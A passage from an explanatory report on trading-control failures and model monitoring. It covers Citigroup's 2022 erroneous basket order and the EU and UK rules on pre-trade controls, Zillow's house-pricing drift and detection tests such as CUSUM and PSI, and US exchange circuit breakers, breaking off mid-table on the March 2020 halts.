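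The algorithm the trader had chosen limited the damage. It was designed to trade close to the volume-weighted average price, so it split each order into small pieces and spread them over the day according to the usual trading volume. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. An algorithm designed to sell immediately would probably have sold far more.

The suspensions worked like circuit breakers, since an order stayed stopped until staff released it. Most occurred because an order was generating messages too quickly. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the limit on this movement from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. This control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that a 5 per cent limit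 would have suspended more.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Both regulators say that the sales "coincided" with the fall but don't say how much of it Citigroup caused. The error cost the firm $48 million. After 30 per cent discounts for settling, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The Bank of England gives the total as £61.6 million. The PRA's fine also covered four years of weak controls, which it had repeatedly warned the firm about.

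### Why 711 warnings did not stop the order

At 08:56 a single pop-up presented 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. The system didn't require this, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed every soft block. The same list contained 65 warnings from hard blocks, so the trader could easily miss that some orders were too extreme for the system to send at all.

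The list was also repetitive. Most of the warnings were for orders in one stock that exceeded $50 million or 30 per cent of the stock's average daily volume, so the same mistake appeared hundreds of times. The most useful warning was about the basket's total, which had a soft limit of $100 million. According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the list. Because market data was missing, it showed the words "cannot be found" instead of the total.

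Traders had also seen this pop-up many times before. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, one said it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Suppose the pop-up appears for 500 baskets a year, and one of them contains a serious mistake. A trader who always overrides the warning will be right 499 times but will let the serious mistake through. Hospital staff can develop alarm fatigue in the same way.

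A shorter warning might not have been enough. The next box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had just seen the expected figure elsewhere and was probably confirming a decision already made. A stronger check would ask the trader to type the intended value in dollars and compare it with the system's own total. If the trader had typed 58 million, the system's total would have been more than 3,000 times larger, and the check would have stopped the order.

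Citigroup's systems also sent alerts to other staff, but nobody told the trader about the error. The team that monitored the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and did not pass them on. Its staff were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the incident at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

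### Why firms keep the override

A firm could replace its soft blocks with hard ones, but some very large orders are legitimate. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to transfer 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank, which meant buying and selling that number at the day's closing price. The order was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume. The 95 per cent hard block that Citigroup extended to such orders after the 2022 error would apparently have stopped this one. A client who needs the day's closing price can't wait until the next morning for a manager to approve an exception.

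A hard block set high enough for such clients will let smaller mistakes through. In May 2022 Citigroup gave its London desk a $4 billion limit on baskets, like the one in New York. If a trader who meant to sell $58 million entered 50 times that amount, the basket would be worth $2.9 billion, twice what Citigroup sold by mistake, and would still pass. A hard limit of $100 million would catch the error, but it would also have blocked the client's trade that morning, which was more than ten times the limit. A soft block is useful for orders between these two limits, because their size alone doesn't show whether they are mistakes.

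Managers still need to monitor how traders override soft blocks. Two internal reviews in 2020 found that managers of Citigroup's share-trading business in the region were not doing this. Monitoring can identify limits whose warnings traders dismiss every day. The firm should change or remove those limits so that the remaining warnings get more attention.

Hard limits also become less effective if traders can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders who quoted prices for equity derivatives made about 985 changes to a maximum trade size without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, but the traders did not know they needed approval for any change.

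### MiFID II and RTS 6

The EU regulates algorithmic trading through Article 17 of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and a technical standard known as RTS 6. The British regulators fined Citigroup under their own rules, which contain similar duties. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the regulator.

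Like the American market access rule, RTS 6 requires checks before an order reaches the market. Firms must limit the value and number of shares in each order and reject orders priced outside a set range. They must also limit how many messages they send and how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. These last two limits can catch a flood of small orders like Knight's.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to.

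Firms must test their systems before deployment, including the connection to each trading venue. Under the rules for controlled deployment, a firm may introduce or substantially update a system only with authorisation from someone designated by senior management, and only within trading limits set in advance. This resembles the first stage of a staged rollout, because the limits cap the loss from a fault that testing missed. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Each year they must assess and report on their algorithms, their governance, their plans for disruption and their compliance with Article 17.

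An incident at Citigroup in 2021 shows why firms need to test changes to their controls as well as to their algorithms. In January the firm switched off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against repeated orders. In May the system began to generate about 600 orders a second for one stock, and the disabled control sent no alert.

The exchange discovered the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of those came after 14:27. Citigroup could cancel its orders, but it took up to 18 minutes to do so. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems individually but did not test how orders passed between them.

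### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' pre-trade controls with national supervisors in 2024, after what it calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. The review found that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). ESMA then published guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, on 26 February 2026.

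The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. It may still influence inspections, since ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in them. The law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

ESMA states that firms must have hard pre-trade blocks and strongly recommends that they also have soft ones. If a trader or trading desk can override a block, ESMA does not count it as hard. Traders also should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, and any change to the block's limit should involve the risk and compliance departments.

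ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's single click would not meet this standard. Re-entry may not catch every error, because a trader who has confused two boxes could confuse them again. ESMA also wants the staff who monitor trading to see soft blocks and to receive an alert when several trip.

ESMA expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent. Knight lacked that second check. Citigroup's parent orders were themselves wrong, so a suitable limit on them would have helped, but comparing them with their child orders would not.

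The briefing advises firms to test changes to their limits, alerts and kill switch, as well as changes to the algorithm. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It also recommends testing pre-trade controls before use, and again after an incident or a major change in market conditions, and counting how often each control trips. A review like this could have led Citigroup to restore its 5 per cent price limit before 2022.

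A firm that buys or outsources its algorithms remains responsible for them. Its contract should let it suspend trading without the supplier's consent, because a kill switch that depends on the supplier may not work when the supplier itself fails. A firm may outsource risk management, but it still needs someone in-house to help set the limits.

The briefing says relatively little about AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses it, the briefing notes, and the AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. ESMA wants firms to consider AI in their yearly self-assessment, to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions, and to set limits that allow for the full range of signals an AI model might send to the trading software.

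That advice on limits is probably more useful than the demand for explanations, at least for stopping oversized orders. Firms may struggle to explain why a complex model produced a particular signal, but a hard block on an order's value works without an explanation, whether the order came from a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent.

### What remains after a firm cancels its orders

The kill switch in RTS 6 applies to unexecuted orders, so it can't undo completed trades. When Citigroup's trader cancelled the basket, the firm had already sold 24 times the intended value of shares. The sales exceeded its entire $1.075 billion exposure from the client's trade. The shares were all European, while the client's index was global, so they were a poor hedge even for the part of the exposure they matched in value. Citigroup lost about 3.4 cents per dollar of shares sold, compared with about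 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions at Knight.

Cancelling orders can also create a risk by interrupting a hedge. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares from a client and starts selling index futures to protect itself against a fall in prices. A fault appears elsewhere in the firm, and someone cancels every order when the firm has sold only $40 million of futures. The other $60 million of shares is unprotected, and a 2 per cent fall in the market would cost the firm $1.2 million, even though the hedging program was working correctly.

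Citigroup's 2018 transfer shows how costly a half-completed transaction can be, although nobody used a kill switch. The exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale because each exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split the purchase and bought 2 million shares in the closing auction, but noticed only afterwards that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's monitoring software did not show that the two orders belonged together. Staff need the same information before they cancel an order, so that they know which hedge they are removing.

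A kill switch can be more selective, since RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel "any or all" of their orders. If staff know which trader or program is at fault, they can cancel only the orders from that source and leave the hedges in place. If they don't know, cancelling everything is usually safer, because a faulty program can keep adding to the firm's position, while an existing position loses money only if prices move against it.

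The cancellation must also include the parent orders, or the algorithm may replace the cancelled child orders with new ones. In 2021 Citigroup's staff stopped the repeated orders by cancelling the parent. In 2022 the trader saw at 09:07 that the firm had a short position in European shares, but needed several attempts to cancel the basket and didn't finish until 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, the firm would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

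After a cancellation, the fallback state has to include a way to trade, because the firm may need to complete a hedge or reverse an unwanted position. The system could accept only orders that reduce the firm's overall risk, but this works only if the firm's records are accurate and link each hedge to the position it protects. Otherwise, the system could block trades the firm needs or allow trades that increase its losses. A trader with a separate connection to the market could place the necessary orders by hand, but those orders would still need hard blocks, because a trader under pressure could easily make another typing error.

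## Zillow's house-pricing model and the detection of slow drift

Knight Capital's loss took 45 minutes, so nobody could mistake it for ordinary bad luck, but a model that sets slightly wrong prices can run for months before its errors stand out. Zillow, an American property website, faced this problem when it bought thousands of houses at prices based on an algorithm. The problem is called drift, which is a change in a system's inputs, outputs or errors since the organisation approved it.

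### Ten thousand unsold houses

Zillow Offers, which started in 2018, bought houses, renovated them and resold them. Zillow did not intend to bet on rising prices, and it aimed to keep its average return per house within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the company's November 2021 earnings call that the plan depended on forecasting a house's price three to six months ahead.

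The return rose above that range in the second quarter of 2021, with a gain of 5.76 per cent, and Zillow expected it to fall below the range in the fourth, with a loss of 5 to 7 per cent. Zillow expected this loss even though house prices had risen by a record 19.9 per cent in the year to August 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and its own researchers expected another 13.6 per cent over the year from October. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, said that its forecasts had lagged behind the rise early in the year and that it had decided to buy faster. Price growth then slowed sharply.

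In September 2020 Zillow owned 665 houses. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, which left it with about 10,000, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. It paused new purchases in October and blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to recover. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses, which a halt to new offers could not prevent because they were mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

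Zillow (2022) later reported write-downs of $405 million for the two quarters, about $160 million less than forecast. The estimates made at the closure were therefore also wrong, but on the pessimistic side. The 8,353 houses sold in the fourth quarter still lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, or 6.2 per cent of the sale price. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

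Barton said Zillow was closing the business because house prices had proved far less predictable than it had expected. He thought the company could fix its forecasts in most markets, but could not reduce the amount of capital it would have to risk at 10 or 20 times the size. If 10,000 houses worth $400,000 each share a pricing error, each percentage point of error costs $40 million, or $400 million to $800 million at 10 to 20 times that scale.

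### The model, the managers or the growth target

Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) summarised their allegations when it allowed them to sue as a class. They allege that Zillow had a target of buying 5,000 houses a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it started "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent. In a document published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), the plaintiffs allege that executives had decided the model was pricing houses too low, and that they told the market they had improved it while overriding it. A case summary by the legal research site Midpage puts the increases at 4 to 8 percentage points. It also includes an allegation that Zillow cut its payments to contractors, some of whom then refused the work, so that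 houses waited longer for renovation.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review the class certification, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

The published figures allow a rough test of the two accounts. The average return fell by about 12 percentage points from the second quarter to the fourth. If the forecasts assumed that prices would keep rising at 19.9 per cent a year, but prices rose at 13.6 per cent instead, the forecasts would be too high by about 3 per cent of the purchase price over six months. The managers' alleged increases to offers would account for another 4 to 8 points. On these assumptions, the slowdown explains only a minor part of the fall, and the increases would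 explain more. But the 13.6 per cent was also a forecast, and the increases may not have applied to every house. The growth target is relevant to both accounts because it gave Zillow a reason to buy faster and managers a reason to raise offers.

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by logging the model's price and the human adjustment separately for each house. Suppose the model suggests $400,000, a manager adds $28,000, and the house brings in $402,000 after costs. The company loses $26,000, but would have gained $2,000 at the model's price. The log can't show whether the owner would have sold at $400,000, just as a lender's records can't show whether a declined applicant would have repaid a loan.

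### Inputs, outputs and errors

The three kinds of drift become visible at different times:

| Kind of drift | Example in house buying | When the company can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More owners of expensive houses ask for an offer | The same day |
| Outputs | The average offer rises compared with recent local sales | The same day |
| Errors | Houses resell for less than the model forecast | Three to six months later |

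Errors are the only direct evidence that the model has become worse. A change in inputs may be harmless, for instance if the company expands into a city where the model works equally well. Errors can also grow while the inputs look the same, because an unchanged house can resell for less than it would have six months earlier.

The company can get some evidence about errors without waiting months. A forecast of the resale price combines an estimate of the house's current value with an estimate of how prices will move, and the company can check the first against houses that other people sell this month. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports such a check for the Zestimate, its public valuation tool. The median error was 2.65 per cent for houses listed for sale, where the asking price is a strong clue, and 7.26 per cent for the rest. Errors on single houses partly cancel out across thousands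 of purchases, but an error in the estimate of price growth, which the company can check only by waiting, affects every house in the same direction.

The share of owners who accept an offer is another early signal. About 10 per cent of serious sellers accepted Zillow's. If that share rose to 15 per cent in a week with no obvious cause, the offers had probably become too generous. Managers who had raised offers to buy more houses might see the same rise as success.

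Some monitoring systems use the model's own confidence scores to estimate its errors before the outcomes arrive. According to *FMMO* (2026), the main weakness of this method is that it infers a decline in performance without the true outcomes. The method is particularly risky for house prices. In the economic model of *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023), sellers rely on published algorithmic prices, and the resulting sales feed back into the algorithm. The algorithm becomes over-confident because its owner tests its predictions against prices they have influenced. The paper assumes that neither the sellers nor the platform corrects this, so it describes a risk but doesn't estimate its size at Zillow.

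### The cumulative-sum test

Once the errors arrive, the company must decide whether a few bad weeks are chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with a trip when S(t) > h.

Here x(t) is the average amount by which that week's resale prices fell short of the forecasts. The company standardizes it by subtracting the normal average and dividing by the normal week-to-week standard deviation. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum can never go below zero. A common choice for k is half the shift the company wants to detect.

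Suppose the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. A lasting shortfall of 2 points, the edge of Zillow's target range, is then a shift of one unit. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten invented weeks might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

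In week 3 the sum is 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, and in week 4 it is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The sum passes 5 in week 10, although no single week's value reached 2.

Statisticians choose k and h by the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the test signals. A standard approximation is

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the true shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938 weeks between false trips. With a shift of one unit, Δ is 0.5 and the test takes about 10 weeks to trip. A simpler rule that trips when a single week exceeds three units would have a false trip about once in 741 weeks, but would need 44 weeks on average to catch the same shift.

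The often-quoted figure of one false trip in 465 periods applies to a two-sided test, which keeps a separate sum for deviations in each direction and so has about twice as many false trips as a one-sided test. A company that buys houses needs the two-sided test. Zillow's unexpected gain in the second quarter of 2021 showed that its forecasts were already wrong by more than its target allowed. The company responded to the gain by buying more houses, and a test for losses alone would not have tripped.

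### A thousand markets at once

House prices are local, so a company might run a separate test in each of 1,000 neighbourhoods. A one-sided test that gives one false trip in 938 weeks will then give about one a week somewhere. The company can raise h, but it will detect real shifts later:

| h | False trips a year in 1,000 markets | Weeks to catch a shift of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 10 |
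| 8 | 3 | 16 |
| 12 | One in about 20 years | 24 |

Splitting the data also makes each test weaker. Zillow sold about 233 houses a week in the third quarter of 2021, or roughly one a month in each of 1,000 neighbourhoods. If the error on a single house has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, a shortfall of 2 percentage points is a fifth of a standard deviation. A monthly test tuned to a shift that small, with the same average of 938 periods between false trips, would take about nine years to detect it.

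Pooling all the sales reduces noise less than it would if errors on different houses were independent. The average error of 233 houses would have a standard deviation of about 0.65 per cent if the errors were independent, but 2.3 per cent if each pair had a correlation of just 0.05. If the errors were correlated to that degree, a company that assumed independence would treat a week one standard deviation worse than average as more than three standard deviations worse, and would often halt the business needlessly.

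Related errors also make false trips arrive in clusters. A rise in mortgage rates can affect hundreds of markets in the same month, so a company may see no trips for a year and then 300 in a week. It can deal with this by testing the national average first, then each market's deviation from it. Errors can also be related over time. If half of each week's deviation carries over into the next, the average time between false trips falls from more than 900 weeks to fewer than 100, by a rough calculation. The company therefore needs to set h from its own past data rather than from a published table.

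### Houses that resell months later

While the company waits for resale prices, it keeps buying. The cost of a pricing fault before a trip is roughly

houses bought per week × (weeks until resale + weeks until the test trips) × loss per house.

Zillow was buying about 745 houses a week. If houses take 17 weeks to resell and the shortfall is 2 points, or $8,000 a house, the test trips 10 weeks after the first resales. By then the company has bought about 20,000 houses at the wrong price and stands to lose $161 million. If the shortfall is 6 points, or $24,000 a house, the test trips two or three weeks after the first resales, but the loss is about $350 million. Nearly all of that loss comes from houses bought during the 17-week wait, so even a test that tripped on the first resale would have saved only about an eighth of it.

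The earliest resales after a fault begins will also look better than the rest, because attractive, well-priced houses sell quickly while overpriced ones stay on the market. The company should therefore group houses by the week it bought them and track what share of each group remains unsold after, say, 60 days. Cuts in asking prices are another sign that appears before the sale.

### The population stability index

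Because errors arrive late, many companies watch inputs instead. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. The analyst sorts the old data into bins, often ten, and compares the share of old and new cases in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 30 per cent of houses used to cost less than $300,000, 40 per cent cost between $300,000 and $450,000, and 30 per cent cost more. The shares are now 15, 35 and 50 per cent. The three price bands add 0.104, 0.007 and 0.102 to the population stability index (PSI), for a total of 0.21. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, though some analysts use 0.2 as the threshold for a large change.

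These limits have no direct link to a model's accuracy. A general rise in prices could produce the 0.21 by moving houses into higher bins, even if the model had forecast the rise perfectly. When price growth then slowed, the mix of houses might barely change, and the PSI could stay near zero while the losses grew.

The usual limits also don't vary with sample size. With ten bins and a large set of old data, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, where n is the number of new cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanged set of census records, so every alarm was false. With a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. A company that buys 50 houses a week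 in a region would need to pool at least a month of purchases for the PSI to be much use.

Singh found far fewer false alarms with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On average, it raised an alarm on at most 0.4 of the 30 days. That result looks too good, because even one test a day at the 5 per cent level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for multiple tests, greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The finding about the PSI and small batches is more convincing because probability calculations support it.

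### Whether drift alarms predict worse performance

A statistically correct alarm can have no practical importance, and Singh did not measure any model's accuracy. *DriftGuard* (2026) comes closer to doing so, with experiments on supply-chain forecasts. A detector monitoring forecast errors caught 92 per cent of the drifts but needed 12 days to tell them from normal variation. Statistical tests needed six days and gave more false alarms. The researchers combined several detectors and acted only when their results agreed, which reduced unnecessary retraining to about once a month. After the most severe drifts, retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the system refers these cases to people.

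FMMO takes the opposite approach and raises an alert if any one of its methods detects a decline. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 80 per cent of real faults and give a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet periods. Acting when any one of them raises an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults, with false alarms in 14 per cent of quiet periods. Requiring two to agree catches 90 per cent, with false alarms in less than 1 per cent. The first rule suits alerts for an analyst to review, and the second suits halting the system. Real detectors often watch the same data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

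*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) scores alarms by their consequences. It credits a correct alarm with the accuracy gained by retraining and deducts the same amount for a missed one. This is a better standard than counting statistical changes, but it requires the true outcomes, which a company that resells houses would have only months later. The experiments on supply chains and wireless networks also used systems that can be retrained on fresh data. They offer little evidence about whether an alarm about input data in May would predict a loss on houses resold in October.

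### Smaller offers before a full stop

A company that can't yet tell whether an alarm is real can respond in steps. In the ten-week example, it could lower every offer by 2 points when S passes 3, and stop buying when S passes 5. The first step would have come in week 7, three weeks before the trip. On average, a limit of 3 catches a shift of one unit in about six weeks and gives a false trip about every 119 weeks. A false trip every two years or so is tolerable if the company loses only some purchases, but much less so if it closes the business and sends contractors away.

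Lower offers also change which owners sell. Suppose the model values two houses at $400,000, but one is worth $380,000 because of a damp basement that only its owner knows about. If the company offers $392,000, the owner of the sound house may refuse while the other accepts. Lower offers therefore reduce the number of purchases more reliably than they restore the profit on each house. The company should also apply the reduction to the final offer, because a manager with a buying target could otherwise add back more than the breaker took off.

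None of these steps helps with houses the company already owns or has agreed to buy. A limit on the number of these houses protects the company even if every drift detector fails. At a loss of $24,000 a house, the company would lose $240 million on 10,000 houses but $72 million on 3,000. However, Barton said that Zillow Offers would become consistently profitable only at a much larger scale. If the largest stock a company can safely hold is too small to make a profit, better monitoring won't make the business viable.

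## Price bands and market-wide halts on United States exchanges

Knight Capital and Citigroup could each have contained their losses with a suitable limit on their own orders. But such a limit can't account for what other firms' algorithms are doing, and a market can crash even if every firm stays within its own limits. Exchanges therefore run circuit breakers that monitor prices and stop trading in either a single share or all shares, depending on the kind.

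### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Drum (2010), in *What Caused Flash Crash*, reports that the official inquiry found that one firm's attempt to hedge its investments set off the plunge, without any market manipulation. The firm's algorithm was selling E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

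According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings, including the firm using the algorithm, sold about 80,000 in total, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. That left some 30,000 for short-term traders to absorb.

A limit like the one Knight needed wouldn't have caught this, because the firm was selling what it meant to sell. The firm's own systems also couldn't show that other investors were selling another 45,000 contracts.

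At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker paused E-mini trading on CME, a Chicago exchange, for five seconds. The breaker trips when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and then rose.

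CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME was judging its own breaker, but in slides presented that May, the SEC (2010) also dates the rebound from the pause. The firm's algorithm went on selling until 2:51, into a rising market, which fits CME's explanation that the market had been short of buyers. However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day just as the pause began, and any move from a day's lowest price must be upward.

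The pause covered only futures, and shares kept trading. About 14 per cent of securities fell more than 10 per cent below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent. Those trades used stub quotes, which were very low offers to buy that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. The breaker for the whole share market required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would probably not have tripped it, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

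The SEC then banned stub quotes. The exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, later replaced them with a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down, and rewrote the market-wide rules.

### Limit Up-Limit Down for a $50 share

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, and it became permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the procedure.

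The centre of the band is the reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The system updates the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. For shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for the large companies and funds.

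Take a large company's share with a reference price of $50:

lower band = $50 − 0.05 × $50 = $47.50

upper band = $50 + 0.05 × $50 = $52.50

Suppose sellers push the price down until the cheapest shares on offer cost $47.50. The share then enters a limit state, in which it can trade at $47.50 but no lower. If buyers take those shares or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, ordinary trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, then reopens trading with an auction. A careless order to sell at any price can no longer trade at one cent, because the band prevents trades below $47.50.

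The 15-second wait avoids most pauses. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about eight in nine limit states ended without a pause.

Because the reference price moves with the share price, the bands can fail to stop a steady decline. If a share traded evenly and fell by 0.5 per cent a minute, the reference price would stay within about 3 per cent of it. The share would fall from $50 to $37 in an hour without touching its lower band.

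### The 7, 13 and 20 per cent thresholds

Unlike the price bands, the market-wide breaker can respond to a gradual fall during the day, because it compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. If every share fell by 0.5 per cent a minute from the opening, the breaker would trip after about 15 minutes. The table assumes the index closed at 6,000 the day before.

| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value | Action |
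|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 per cent | 5,580 | All shares stop for 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13 per cent | 5,220 | All shares stop for 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20 per cent | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each trip once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. Level 3 can trip at any time in the regular session.

The exchanges reached these numbers by trial and error. After the Dow fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, they set limits of 250 and 400 points, then 12 and 19 per cent of the index. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first limit to 350 points in 1997, but the Dow was down only 4.54 per cent when the breaker tripped for the first time, in October of that year. It fell another 200 points after the reopening, and a second trip closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running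 out, so this was close to a false trip.

The exchanges switched to percentage limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998. Those limits proved too high in 2010, and the present ones date from 2012. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which gives this history, acknowledges that nobody can set the levels with "surgical precision".

### 24 August 2015 and the price of funds

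On Monday 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the 9:30 opening. By 9:35, SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, was 7.8 per cent below Friday's close, according to an SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The shares in the index, valued at their latest trades, fell as much as 8 per cent. The published index fell only 5.2 per cent, so the market-wide breaker didn't trip.

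The index was wrong because it took each share's price from the exchange that listed it. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading in many of its shares late that morning, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the index companies it listed. The calculation still used Friday's price for the rest. If half of an index by value is down 10 per cent and the other half hasn't opened, this method gives a fall of 5 per cent.

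The breakers for single securities did trip 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if such a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares in it, which pulls the two prices together. The firms can't do this safely when some of the shares haven't started trading, or when a pause may leave them holding a fund they can't sell. As a result, some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

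Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pause.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) offers a closer comparison, using three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in the iShares fund, IVV, paused twice that day, while SPY and Vanguard's fund had no pauses. Between IVV's pauses, the spread between its best buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the average, compared with about six times for the other two. Since all three funds hold the same shares, something specific to IVV must account for the difference. The pauses may have driven traders away, or traders may have left first and caused the pauses. Cornerstone Research, the consultancy behind the analysis,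 calls it exploratory and didn't try to determine which happened.

The repeated pauses suggest a problem with the re-arm rule. Of the 90 funds that paused in Cornerstone's sample, 74 paused more than once, and one paused 11 times. A fund that reopens at a poor price will soon reach its band again.

S&P later changed its index to use prices from all exchanges. In 2016 the SEC approved a new opening reference price, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* describes. For a share that opens without a trade, the first band now centres on the previous close. The old rule used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which can be meaningless early in the morning. With a best bid of $30 and a best offer of $50, the midpoint is $40, and a share worth $49 would lie outside even a 20 per cent band. Another amendment keeps a paused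 share closed until its listing exchange reopens it, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth* (2017).

### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker tripped four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at Level 1:

| Date | Time of trip | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
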